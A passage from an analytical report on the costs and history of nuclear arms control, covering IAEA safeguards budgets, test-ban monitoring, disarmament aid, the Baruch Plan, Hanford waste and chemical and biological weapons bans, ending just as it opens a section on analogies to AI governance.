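The IAEA can save some effort by assessing a country as a whole. Baker gives the example of a state that has no plant for extracting plutonium from its spent fuel, which would make the fuel hard to use in a weapon. The IAEA can inspect that fuel less often and spend the time on enrichment plants. To do this, it has to believe that the state has no secret extraction plant, and that belief depends partly on the same intelligence tips.

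The €171.4 million is less than the IAEA thinks it needs. Its budget lists another €51 million of verification work and equipment for 2026 that will go ahead only if voluntary contributions cover it. With that and the €1 million for the Japanese plant, the total is €223.7 million.

### Flat budgets and late payments

The IAEA's staff proposed raising the budget in line with inflation, which they expected to be 3.8 percent a year. Member states instead chose "zero nominal growth", which kept the budget at the same number of euros as in 2025. If prices rise at the expected rate, that budget will buy about 7 percent less after two years.

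Flat budgets date back to the 1980s, when a group of large Western contributors began pressing for them across the United Nations system. Governments that cared about a particular program paid for it separately, as Pearls and Irritations recounts, which gave them more say over the agency's priorities. Many governments know that this arrangement does damage. In May 2026 the European Union, in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), told the IAEA's budget committee that repeated flat budgets "entail real cuts" and would eventually affect the agency's work, but it then agreed to support the next flat budget.

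Many members also pay late. In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that it had enough cash to operate only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid for the year, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the budget, and both have increasingly missed their due dates. A member loses its vote only after falling more than two years behind, so it can pay several months late without penalty.

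The IAEA has also built up a €409 million liability for its retired staff's health insurance and has put nothing aside to pay for it.

### Detecting nuclear tests

A test ban is cheaper to verify than a ban on diverting material, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometers and inspectors don't have to enter the country that set it off. The organization set up under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a network of about 300 stations, which draws on earlier American detection research such as Project Vela. Some stations record vibrations in the ground or sound in the oceans and air, and analysts locate an explosion by comparing when the signals reached different stations. Other stations collect radioactive particles and gases, and analysts run weather models backwards to see where the wind brought them from.

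Baker puts the cost of this verification work at about $100 million in 2020, or 81 percent of the organization's budget of $131 million. Building the network cost roughly $1 billion more. The network has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, including the first in 2006, which yielded less than a kiloton and took place before many of the stations existed.

The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, which is good evidence that it can detect tests a country doesn't try to hide, since North Korea announced them. A country that wanted to cheat could set off a very small device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock, and nobody knows how often the network would detect that.

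The treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. Governments have therefore paid for a working verification system for a quarter of a century without a treaty in force, so the monitoring will already be in place if the treaty takes effect.

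### The present value of a permanent budget

A yearly budget has to become a single sum before anyone can compare it with the cleanup liability. For a cost C that recurs every year forever, the present value is:

PV = C / r

At a discount rate of 3 percent, €171.4 million a year, paid indefinitely, has a present value of about €5.7 billion. The present value is €8.6 billion at 2 percent and €2.4 billion at 7 percent. The formula assumes that the budget keeps pace with inflation, which the IAEA's does not. The test-ban network's $100 million a year has a present value of about $3.3 billion at 3 percent.

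DOE's cleanup liability should also be discounted to present value, here at 3 percent a year. Spending $8.5 billion a year until the work is finished has a present value of about $240 billion. The present value of paying for IAEA safeguards forever is less than $7 billion, even at $1.20 to the euro, or about 3 percent of the cleanup figure.

The comparison shows only that cleanup is a much larger activity than inspection, not that a dollar of inspection saves thirty dollars of cleanup. The United States made plutonium at Hanford for its own weapons, outside IAEA safeguards, so more inspectors would not have stopped the tanks there from leaking. Safeguards are meant to keep additional countries from getting nuclear weapons, and no accounts, including DOE's, record the benefit of that.

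Calculating the return on safeguards would require knowing how many countries would have built weapons without inspections. Many had other reasons not to, such as an American security guarantee or the expense. The break-even rule from the first section at least gives the reduction in risk that would justify the spending. Suppose a nuclear war would do $10 trillion of damage. Safeguards cost around $200 million a year, so they would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of such a war by one in 50,000. That seems a small reduction, and many people would guess that safeguards achieve it, but this can't be confirmed from budget records.

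### Paying other countries to disarm

The United States spends far more on proliferation control than the whole world spends on IAEA safeguards. The main program, which DOE's nuclear weapons agency runs, received about $2.4 billion in fiscal 2025, about twelve times the safeguards budget. Part of the money goes to preparing for nuclear emergencies and terrorism. Much of the rest pays for converting research reactors to run without weapons-grade fuel, shipping dangerous material out of countries that can't guard it well, installing radiation detectors at borders, and developing better ways to detect secret nuclear programs. American officials have helped remove or dispose of more than seven tonnes of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries.

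The largest single effort began when the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991. Its long-range nuclear weapons were now spread over four countries, and some of the people guarding them were not getting paid. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million a year on the problem. The Nunn-Lugar program spent roughly $8 billion over two decades and helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles, along with submarines, bombers and chemical weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996.

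The program was not responsible for all of this. Russia had already promised in arms treaties to scrap many of the missiles, and critics in Congress complained that American aid freed up Russian money for new weapons. Supporters answered that a government unable to pay its soldiers would have left the old weapons where they were. That seems plausible for the 1990s but less so for the 2000s, when Russia had oil money again. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2013 and 2014. The budget also leaves out what the disarming countries gave up. Ukraine surrendered its nuclear weapons in return for promises to respect its borders, and Russia broke its promise in 2014.

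Some of the results were cheap. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two dozen bombs by the IAEA's measure, out of a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan received roughly $25 million in cash and aid in return.

The United States bought far more uranium from Russia. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled warheads until it was too weak for a bomb, then sold it as fuel for American power stations. By the last shipment in 2013, Russia had diluted enough for about 20,000 warheads and earned about $17 billion, or about $850,000 per warhead. For much of that period, the fuel supplied around a tenth of American electricity.

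Taxpayers paid very little of the $17 billion. An American company, initially owned by the government, bought the fuel and resold it to utilities, which would have had to buy fuel anyway. Congress provided $325 million in the late 1990s, when a dispute over part of the payment threatened the deal. The imports also competed with America's aging enrichment industry, and utilities came to depend on Russian supplies, which Congress voted to ban in 2024. These drawbacks were small compared with the benefit of removing 20,000 warheads' worth of uranium.

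Plutonium is much harder to get rid of than uranium from a warhead, which only has to be mixed with ordinary uranium. No such simple dilution exists for plutonium. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium. DOE began building a plant at Savannah River to turn the American share into reactor fuel, but canceled the project in 2018 with the plant unfinished. By then it had spent more than $5 billion, well over half as much as the Pentagon spent on the entire Nunn-Lugar program.

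Given this contrast, an average cost per warhead is not a useful figure. Nunn-Lugar and the uranium purchase were cheap because Russia was willing, American officials moved quickly, and much of the material had a market value. Both were payments to deal with weapons that already existed, so they are legacy costs of the arms race.

### The track record

Baker also examined how often verification has failed. He looked at the strongest widely used system for each kind of nuclear agreement: safeguards with an Additional Protocol, on-site inspections under the later treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the test-ban network. He found no known major failure in any of them. There had been at most a few serious attempts to cheat, and the systems had detected them all.

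Weaker verification systems did worse, including the IAEA's older agreements, under which Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities without inspectors noticing. Inspectors also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. Iraq came closest to success. Part of its program operated in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and the world learned how far the program had advanced only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

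That failure came mostly from the design of the older agreements. The governments that negotiated them around 1970 assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plants and that most countries could not build one. They also thought that no state would let inspectors roam its territory. After Iraq, governments agreed to the Additional Protocol to fix the rules, but each country has to accept it separately, so the fix has been slow and many countries still have not accepted it.

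The good record of the stronger systems is limited evidence that they work, because few states have tested them. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons program under an Additional Protocol. States that intend to cheat may refuse to sign one. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had any undeclared nuclear activities. A perfectly hidden program would also be missing from the data, although governments that build a bomb usually want their enemies to know.

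A verification arrangement with a good detection record may still not last. The United States accused Russia of developing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, then left the treaty in 2019. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

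Intelligence agencies also deserve part of the credit for this record. Baker calls their tips irreplaceable for finding secret facilities, and the IAEA gets them for free. The United States spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence. The share spent looking for nuclear programs is secret, but even 1 percent would be about five times the safeguards budget.

### Iran and the cost of enforcement

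When the IAEA finds a violation, it can withdraw technical aid and report the country to the UN Security Council. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties. Other governments decide what to do next and pay for it.

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its uranium enrichment and accept closer monitoring. The monitoring cost the IAEA about €9 million a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran expanded its enrichment and later stopped applying its Additional Protocol. Meanwhile, inspectors had taken environmental samples at three undeclared sites, some of them after tips from other governments. They found uranium particles at all three, which Iran struggled to explain. By June 2025 Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if enriched further.

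On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, in a 12-day campaign that the United States joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

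In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the bombs had not hit. Then a second war began on February 28, 2026, and inspections stopped entirely. They resumed in early June, but only at the Bushehr nuclear power station. The IAEA (2026) told its board that by then it had lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites and had not been able to verify the 440 kilograms for almost a year.

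In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). This did not get the inspectors back in. In November Iran said it couldn't discuss monitoring while under threat of attack (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to inspections, and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Bushehr was still the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter.

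The IAEA's budget includes none of the military spending. In June 2025, American forces reportedly fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors to defend Israel from Iranian missiles. At roughly $13 million each, the interceptors cost as much as six years of safeguards worldwide. That figure excludes the bombers, Israel's spending, the damage in both countries, about a thousand deaths in Iran and the 2026 war.

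How much of this counts as a cost of enforcing nonproliferation is debatable. Israel and the United States said they were stopping Iran from getting a bomb, but they had other quarrels with it too. Grossi considers an attack on any nuclear facility unacceptable. The strikes wrecked the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, but afterward the inspectors no longer knew where the uranium was. The people who ordered the strikes will say the money was well spent if the strikes delayed a bomb that Iran would otherwise have built, but the bombing will look like a very expensive mistake if Iran kept the uranium and now builds a bomb in secret.

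The IAEA's budget shows hardly any of this. The division that inspects Iran and many other countries has €29.3 million for 2026, 0.6 percent more than in 2025.

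## Early attempts at nuclear governance and what they could have saved

Audits and budgets record what governments did. To estimate what an earlier or better decision would have saved, researchers have to use historical cases. Each case happened only once, so researchers have to imagine the alternative. But the cases show what people knew at the time, what they proposed and why it failed, which is enough to make some claimed savings seem more realistic than others.

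### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company.

After seven weeks of study, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, rejected the treaty many people then hoped for, which would have banned atomic bombs and relied on inspectors to enforce the ban. Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve many of the same steps, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what the owner intended to do with the material. They cited an estimate that guarding a single enrichment plant would take 300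 inspectors. They also doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted of looking for bad faith.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, enrichment plant and plutonium-producing reactor. Countries could operate safer reactors under license. Enforcement would be easier because any uranium mine outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants too. According to the report, the aggressor would then need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war.

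*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gave no estimate of the Authority's cost and left its initial financing to later negotiations. The closest figure is in Time's *The Atomic Age*, which reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, told senators in late 1945 that continuing to make bombs would cost $500 million a year, or about $9 billion in 2025 dollars. An Authority running similar plants might have cost about as much, minus whatever it earned from selling electricity. But the United States was going to spend that money anyway, so the extra cost of international control would have been much smaller.

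Discussing the plan with other governments also posed a security risk. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts those governments would need could shorten a five-year bomb program by as much as a year.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union responded five days later with a plan to ban the bomb first and work out controls afterward. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that the negotiators admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and that the talks ended in November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

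Wu criticizes the American side for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. For example, the plan called for an early survey of Soviet uranium but let the United States keep making bombs until a late, unspecified stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that it would have to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go on with the plan.

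In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the failure "overdetermined" and suggest that a fairer plan probably would not have succeeded either. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. American military leaders wanted to keep their bombs because they had too few troops to stop a Soviet invasion of Europe. Many American officials also saw little urgency because they expected to stay ahead for years. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium for a quick program.

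Any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would also have shown it where to bomb the other. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* also give reason to doubt that the talks could have succeeded. Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

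Zaidi and Dafoe list some changes that might have led to a different result, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two powers having equal forces. These are large changes to history, and even with them, the paper adds, an agreement might soon have collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe have better evidence about Washington than about Moscow, and they warn against concluding much from a single case. Still, a few percent seems a generous estimate of the plan's chance of success.

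A more modest agreement might have had a better chance. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) argues that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. The IAEA now relies on the inspection methods that the consultants rejected, according to a history of the period by Y-12, the weapons plant in Tennessee. But inspections might still have failed in 1946. One of the works in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty also let them keep their own weapons, so it required much less of Moscow than Baruch's plan would have.

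### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The proposal started Atoms for Peace, a program in which the United States offered other countries reactors, fuel and training in return for a promise not to use them for weapons. Eighty-one countries approved the statute of the agency, the IAEA.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was cheap to set up. The *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) proposed a budget of $4.089 million (about $47 million in 2025 dollars) through the end of 1958, including preparatory costs. It also proposed 369 staff and another $250,000 for fellowships. The commission considered safeguards as important as health and safety, but it expected so little safeguards work in the first year that it budgeted no additional money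 for them.

Meanwhile, the technology spread quickly. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor peacefully but did not have to accept inspections. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. The United States also trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists. In 1967, it supplied Iran's first reactor.

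It is harder to work out what would have happened without Atoms for Peace. Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union could all export reactors, and the Soviet Union helped China outside the IAEA. France built the reactor that became the center of Israel's weapons program. If the United States had refused to help anyone, some countries would have gone to other suppliers and accepted even weaker conditions. The IAEA might not exist, since many countries joined for the help it offered.

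The United States could have kept the program and been more careful about what it exported. At first it supplied fuel for research reactors enriched to about 20 percent, which is very hard to make into a bomb. In the 1960s it began exporting weapons-grade fuel because reactors performed better with it. Since 1978 it has been paying to convert many of those reactors back to less enriched fuel and to bring the weapons-grade fuel home. Keeping the original limit would have sacrificed some research performance but avoided much of this expense. The United States could have kept that limit without a treaty with Moscow, although the Soviet Union exported weapons-grade fuel too.

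### Project Vela

When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a test ban in Geneva in 1958, a major obstacle was how to check compliance. The Pentagon started Project Vela in September 1959 to improve the detection of nuclear explosions underground, in the atmosphere and in space. Vela is a rare example of a government paying for verification research before it had a treaty to verify.

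The underground part, Vela Uniform, had to find a way to tell small explosions from earthquakes at a great distance, which scientists could not yet do reliably. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, reported that spending started at $10 million in the first fiscal year and rose to a rate of $66 million in the next, or roughly $700 million in 2025 dollars. That rate was about a third of the budget of ARPA, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The money paid for basic research, seismographs around the world, test stations and experimental underground explosions.

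The $66 million rate did not last. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts spending on seismology up to 1970 at $202 million. Its yearly figures for ARPA's seismic research from 1970 to 1987 add up to another $262 million. Together, these come to roughly $3.5 billion in 2025 dollars over 28 years, not counting the satellites.

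The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but still allowed the underground tests that Vela Uniform had set out to detect. The United States had wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union had offered three. The first two Vela satellites, which were meant to watch for explosions in space, went up on October 16, 1963, six days after the treaty took effect, according to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). ARPA also oversaw a worldwide network of seismographs for detecting underground tests, according to *Vela*, a summary by its successor, DARPA.

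The three countries might well have signed the 1963 treaty without Vela. American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test in 1949, so both sides knew that large atmospheric tests were hard to hide. Vela probably made the ban on tests in space easier to accept. Its main contribution came later, when governments could use decades of seismic research to design the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty.

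Vela Uniform could have started in 1954. With five more years of seismic research, the United States might have settled for three inspections, or none, and the treaty might have covered underground tests. The two superpowers went on to conduct more than a thousand of them. In Nevada, American tests left contamination that DOE has no feasible way to remove and does not include in its cleanup liability. But many American weapons designers and senators opposed a complete ban for other reasons, so better seismographs might not have been enough to secure one.

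The research also had side benefits, including a new branch of astronomy based on gamma rays. Sandia credits the satellites with a soldering process that, by a 1989 estimate, was saving industry about $250 million a year. Sandia has an interest in reporting a large number, and better soldering was not the reason for funding Vela. Still, verification research can pay back part of its cost even when negotiations fail.

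### What officials knew about waste

Wartime haste and shortages are a good excuse for the engineers' choices in 1943 about the first tanks at Hanford, but not for what came later. In 1948 a safety advisory board warned the Atomic Energy Commission that continuing its waste disposal methods for decades would create "the gravest of problems." By 1956 Hanford's operators suspected that a tank was leaking. In 1957 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended burying the most radioactive waste in salt formations, and the IAEA Preparatory Commission called for early international standards on waste disposal because of the danger to air, seas and rivers.

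The Atomic Energy Commission was also using better methods at sites other than Hanford. In Idaho it stored waste from reprocessed reactor fuel in stainless steel tanks, and in 1963 it began turning the liquid into dry granules. None of those tanks has leaked, though some of the pipes around them have. At Savannah River, the first tanks had a partial second wall of steel to catch leaks. But at Hanford the commission kept building single-walled carbon steel tanks until 1964. DOE now assumes that 67 of them have leaked a total of around a million gallons.

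In 1952 doctors from the Public Health Service reported high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in uranium mines and recommended ventilation. European doctors had linked work in such mines to lung cancer decades earlier. The federal government did not set an enforceable radon limit for American mines until the late 1960s.

In these cases, people with the relevant expertise gave a warning and the remedy already existed, but the commission put production first.

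### What careful handling could have avoided

Careful handling would have reduced some kinds of cost far more than others. The table gives a rough judgment for each.

| Cost | Better handling, same arsenal | Fewer weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated soil and groundwater | Large saving | Some saving |
| Sick miners and plant workers | Large saving | Some saving |
| Liquid waste in tanks | Less volume, fewer leaks, better records | Saving roughly in line with the plutonium not made |
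| Demolition of reactors and plants | Small saving | Large saving only for plants never built |
| Secure storage of plutonium and spent fuel | Small saving | Large saving |

Making plutonium always produces highly radioactive waste. Even if Hanford had used perfect tanks, DOE would still have to solidify their contents and bury them somewhere, and it would still own nine plutonium reactors and several very contaminated chemical plants. Good tanks did not prevent high cleanup costs in Idaho, where about 900,000 gallons of liquid never went through the drying process and DOE spent more than a billion dollars on a treatment plant that did not start work on that waste until 2023.

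A comparison with Savannah River gives some idea of the possible savings. If Hanford's tank waste cost as little per gallon as Savannah River's, treating it would cost about $50 billion instead of $177 billion, and DOE's whole cleanup liability would be about 23 percent smaller. Better tanks can't account for the whole difference, because Savannah River also used carbon steel and some of the gap comes from recent decisions about glass and grout. But the calculation also leaves out possible savings on soil, landfills and other sites. A reasonable guess is that careful handling could have saved between 10 and 20 percent of the liability, though an engineer with the original construction records could make a much better estimate.

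The United States might also have built fewer weapons without a treaty if it had charged the armed services for their warheads, which Schwartz points out they got free. The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and the country now manages with around 3,700. Some of that growth was a response to the Soviet Union, but a general who had to choose between a warhead and a tank battalion might have ordered fewer warheads.

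### How much early spending the cleanup bill would justify

DOE's liability at the start of fiscal 2025, $544.5 billion, provides a real figure for the break-even rule from the first section. If the whole amount fell due in 50 years, its present value at a 3 percent discount rate would be about $124 billion. It would then be worth spending up to about $6 billion on a measure with an expected saving of 5 percent, whether that meant a certain saving of 5 percent or a one-in-five chance of saving 25 percent.

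The table varies both numbers. It gives the most that would be worth spending, in billions of dollars.

| Discount rate | Present value of the bill | 1% expected saving | 5% expected saving | 10% expected saving | 20% expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 202 | 2.0 | 10.1 | 20.2 | 40.5 |
| 3% | 124 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 24.8 |
| 5% | 47 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| 7% | 18 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

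Raising the discount rate from 2 percent to 7 percent cuts the justified spending by a factor of 11, so the choice of rate matters about as much as whether the measure saves 1 percent of the bill or 10 percent.

The 50 years is only a round number. An official deciding in 1950 would have faced almost 40 years without large cleanup costs, then about $230 billion of spending up to 2025, then the rest of the liability over another 60 years or so. At a 3 percent discount rate, the total was worth roughly $70 billion in 1950, measured in 2025 dollars. An expected saving of 5 percent would have justified spending about $3.4 billion, or $260 million in 1950 dollars. At a 7 percent discount rate, it would have justified only about $20 million in 1950 dollars.

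By Groves's estimate, $260 million, adjusted for inflation, would have paid for less than five months of bomb production. Spending that much on stainless steel, second walls, better records and mine ventilation would have been a good investment at a 3 percent discount rate even if it had saved only a twentieth of the eventual bill. At 7 percent, the case would depend on the cheapest measures and on the benefits to workers' health, because workers fell ill long before the cleanup.

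If the Baruch Plan had a 2 percent chance of success and would have avoided 80 percent of the cleanup, its expected saving was 1.6 percent, or about $2 billion in the 50-year example. Careful waste handling with an 80 percent chance of saving 15 percent would have been worth about $15 billion. Reformers who wanted to reduce the cleanup bill should therefore have put most of their effort into managing the waste tanks.

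### The value of deterrence

The primary aim of the Baruch Plan was to prevent nuclear war, not to save money on cleanup. Its main financial benefit would have been avoiding most of the $5.5 trillion (in 1996 dollars) that *Atomic Audit* found the United States had spent on nuclear weapons. Even a 1 percent chance of avoiding the full amount would have been worth $55 billion before discounting.

Supporters of deterrence would object that this counts the weapons only as a cost. They argue that fear of nuclear war kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting a third world war, so a successful Baruch Plan could have been a disaster. If they are right, the benefit of the weapons could easily exceed their cost, which averaged about $200 billion a year in 2025 dollars. If a conventional war between the superpowers would have done $10 trillion of damage, reducing its yearly chance by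 two percentage points would have been enough for the benefit to match the cost.

But the calculation should also subtract whatever chance of nuclear war the weapons created. Nobody can measure either probability from a single Cold War in which the superpowers never fought each other directly. Historians can point to other reasons for the peace, including exhaustion after 1945, and to several occasions when a nuclear war nearly started by accident.

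Deterrence is a serious objection to claims about what abolition would have saved. It is a much weaker objection to claims about what a smaller arsenal would have saved, because it is hard to see what the last 20,000 warheads deterred that the first 10,000 did not. It has no bearing on the leaking tanks at Hanford, since the leaks did nothing to deter the Soviet Union.

### Chemical weapons

Nuclear weapons may be an unusual case, so the cost of destroying chemical weapons is a useful comparison. In 1985 Congress ordered the Army to destroy its chemical stockpile, about 30,000 tons of nerve and blister agents. The Army expected to spend around $2 billion and finish in 1994, but it finished in July 2023 after spending roughly $40 billion.

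The Army's chemical weapons created a problem similar to Hanford's, because the Army had built them without planning how to take them apart. Its M55 rocket packed nerve agent, explosive and fuel into one sealed tube, and many of the rockets leaked in storage. Residents near the destruction sites objected to incinerators, so the Army had to develop other ways to destroy some of the stockpile. Earlier, it had sunk old munitions at sea or buried them, which was cheap at the time but left another cost for later.

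Destroying the United States' chemical weapons cost $40 billion, or more than a million dollars a ton, and most of them had never had any military use. Designing the weapons so that workers could dismantle them safely would have saved some of that money, but making fewer would have saved much more. The United States decided to get rid of its stockpile long before the treaty banning chemical weapons took effect in 1997, so the $40 billion should not be counted as a cost of arms control.

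The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checks that its members comply with the ban on chemical weapons. It can launch an inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the country concerned cannot refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Syria still used chemical weapons after joining. Verification made it easier to prove the attacks but didn't stop them.

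### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

Governments took a different approach to biological weapons, banning them completely in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but providing no inspectors or formal verification process. Members can consult one another and share information voluntarily. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths the Soviet government blamed on tainted meat.

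Wasil and colleagues note that defectors revealed the program, which the convention's members had not discovered. The United States later paid to dismantle a huge anthrax factory in Kazakhstan. Members saved the cost of an inspectorate, probably tens of millions of dollars a year, but one of the most important members ignored the treaty.

Inspectors might still not have caught the Soviet biological weapons program. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a batch of bacteria is much easier to hide than an enrichment plant. The Soviet Union might also have refused to sign a treaty with inspections, as Stalin had in 1946. The United States rejected a proposed verification system in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets. The choice in 1972 may therefore have been between a treaty without verification and no treaty. If so, the mistake was to sign the treaty and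 then neglect research that might have made verification possible later, as Vela's research did for nuclear tests.

### Late warnings and false alarms

All these examples have a selection problem. People write histories of the warnings that turned out to be right, so a collection of them will make early action look worthwhile. To know whether heeding warnings is worthwhile in general, one would also have to count the warnings that came to nothing and what people spent on them.

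The European Environment Agency has made the best-known attempt to do this, in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). Most of the chapters describe hazards that governments were slow to act on, such as asbestos, leaded petrol and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The asbestos chapter includes an estimate of the cost of delay, which the nuclear literature lacks. A Dutch study found that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have avoided about 34,000 of a projected 52,600 victims and €19 billion of a projected €30 billion in costs, nearly two-thirds of each. A ban in 1965 would have meant acting on suspicion, because scientists suspected but had not yet proved that asbestos caused a rare cancer.

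For the second volume, researchers also examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. In the others, the risk was real or still uncertain, or nobody had taken costly action. One of the four was the swine flu scare of 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived.

Four out of 88 isn't an error rate for warnings, because the list contains only alarms famous enough for somebody to complain about, and the researchers who classified them were sympathetic to precaution. The list also tends to miss benefits that people never received. If safety rules delay a nuclear power station and the town burns coal for another ten years, people die from the smoke, but nobody calls it a false alarm. The studies show that some warnings came early enough to be useful and that waiting for proof did serious damage,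 but they don't show what proportion of warnings justify spending a billion dollars.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many factories, jobs and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive. This problem, called the Collingridge dilemma, is the most general objection to the idea that officials should have acted earlier.

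In their 1946 plan, Barnard and colleagues wanted to let countries run power reactors on "denatured" uranium and plutonium, which they believed would be unsuitable for bombs unless somebody removed the added material in a large and difficult operation. Denaturing works for uranium, but weapons designers later found that they could make a bomb from almost any mixture of plutonium that a reactor produces. If governments had adopted the plan, they might have put hundreds of tons of bomb-usable plutonium in national hands under light supervision. Barnard and colleagues had at least foreseen that they might be wrong, and wanted the Authority to keep doing its own research and to move the line between safe and dangerous activities as knowledge improved.

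Groves was also wrong to be confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to find enough uranium for a bomb. It found enough in Central Asia and Eastern Europe to test one within four years.

The dilemma applies less well to the waste. By 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission had a clear warning, and its program was still small. Most of the plutonium and waste tanks, and nearly all of the warheads, came later. For several years the commission knew enough to change course and was free to do so, but it had no reason to care about cleanup costs that would come due after 1989.

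Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, the cheap measures in the nuclear record look better than the ambitious ones. A stainless steel tank leaves more ways to treat the waste later, and a written inventory lets people know what is in a landfill without digging it up. Vela gave negotiators options that they did not use for decades. The Atomic Development Authority would have been much harder to reverse, because it would have owned every uranium mine in the world by the time anyone discovered the mistake about plutonium.

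## Whether nuclear cost categories carry over to AI

Hanford's waste tanks and the Army's leaking rockets have little in common with a language model, so using them to estimate what AI will cost is arguing by analogy. Politicians already make the comparison. In September 2026 a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). That month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

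### What the analogy is good for

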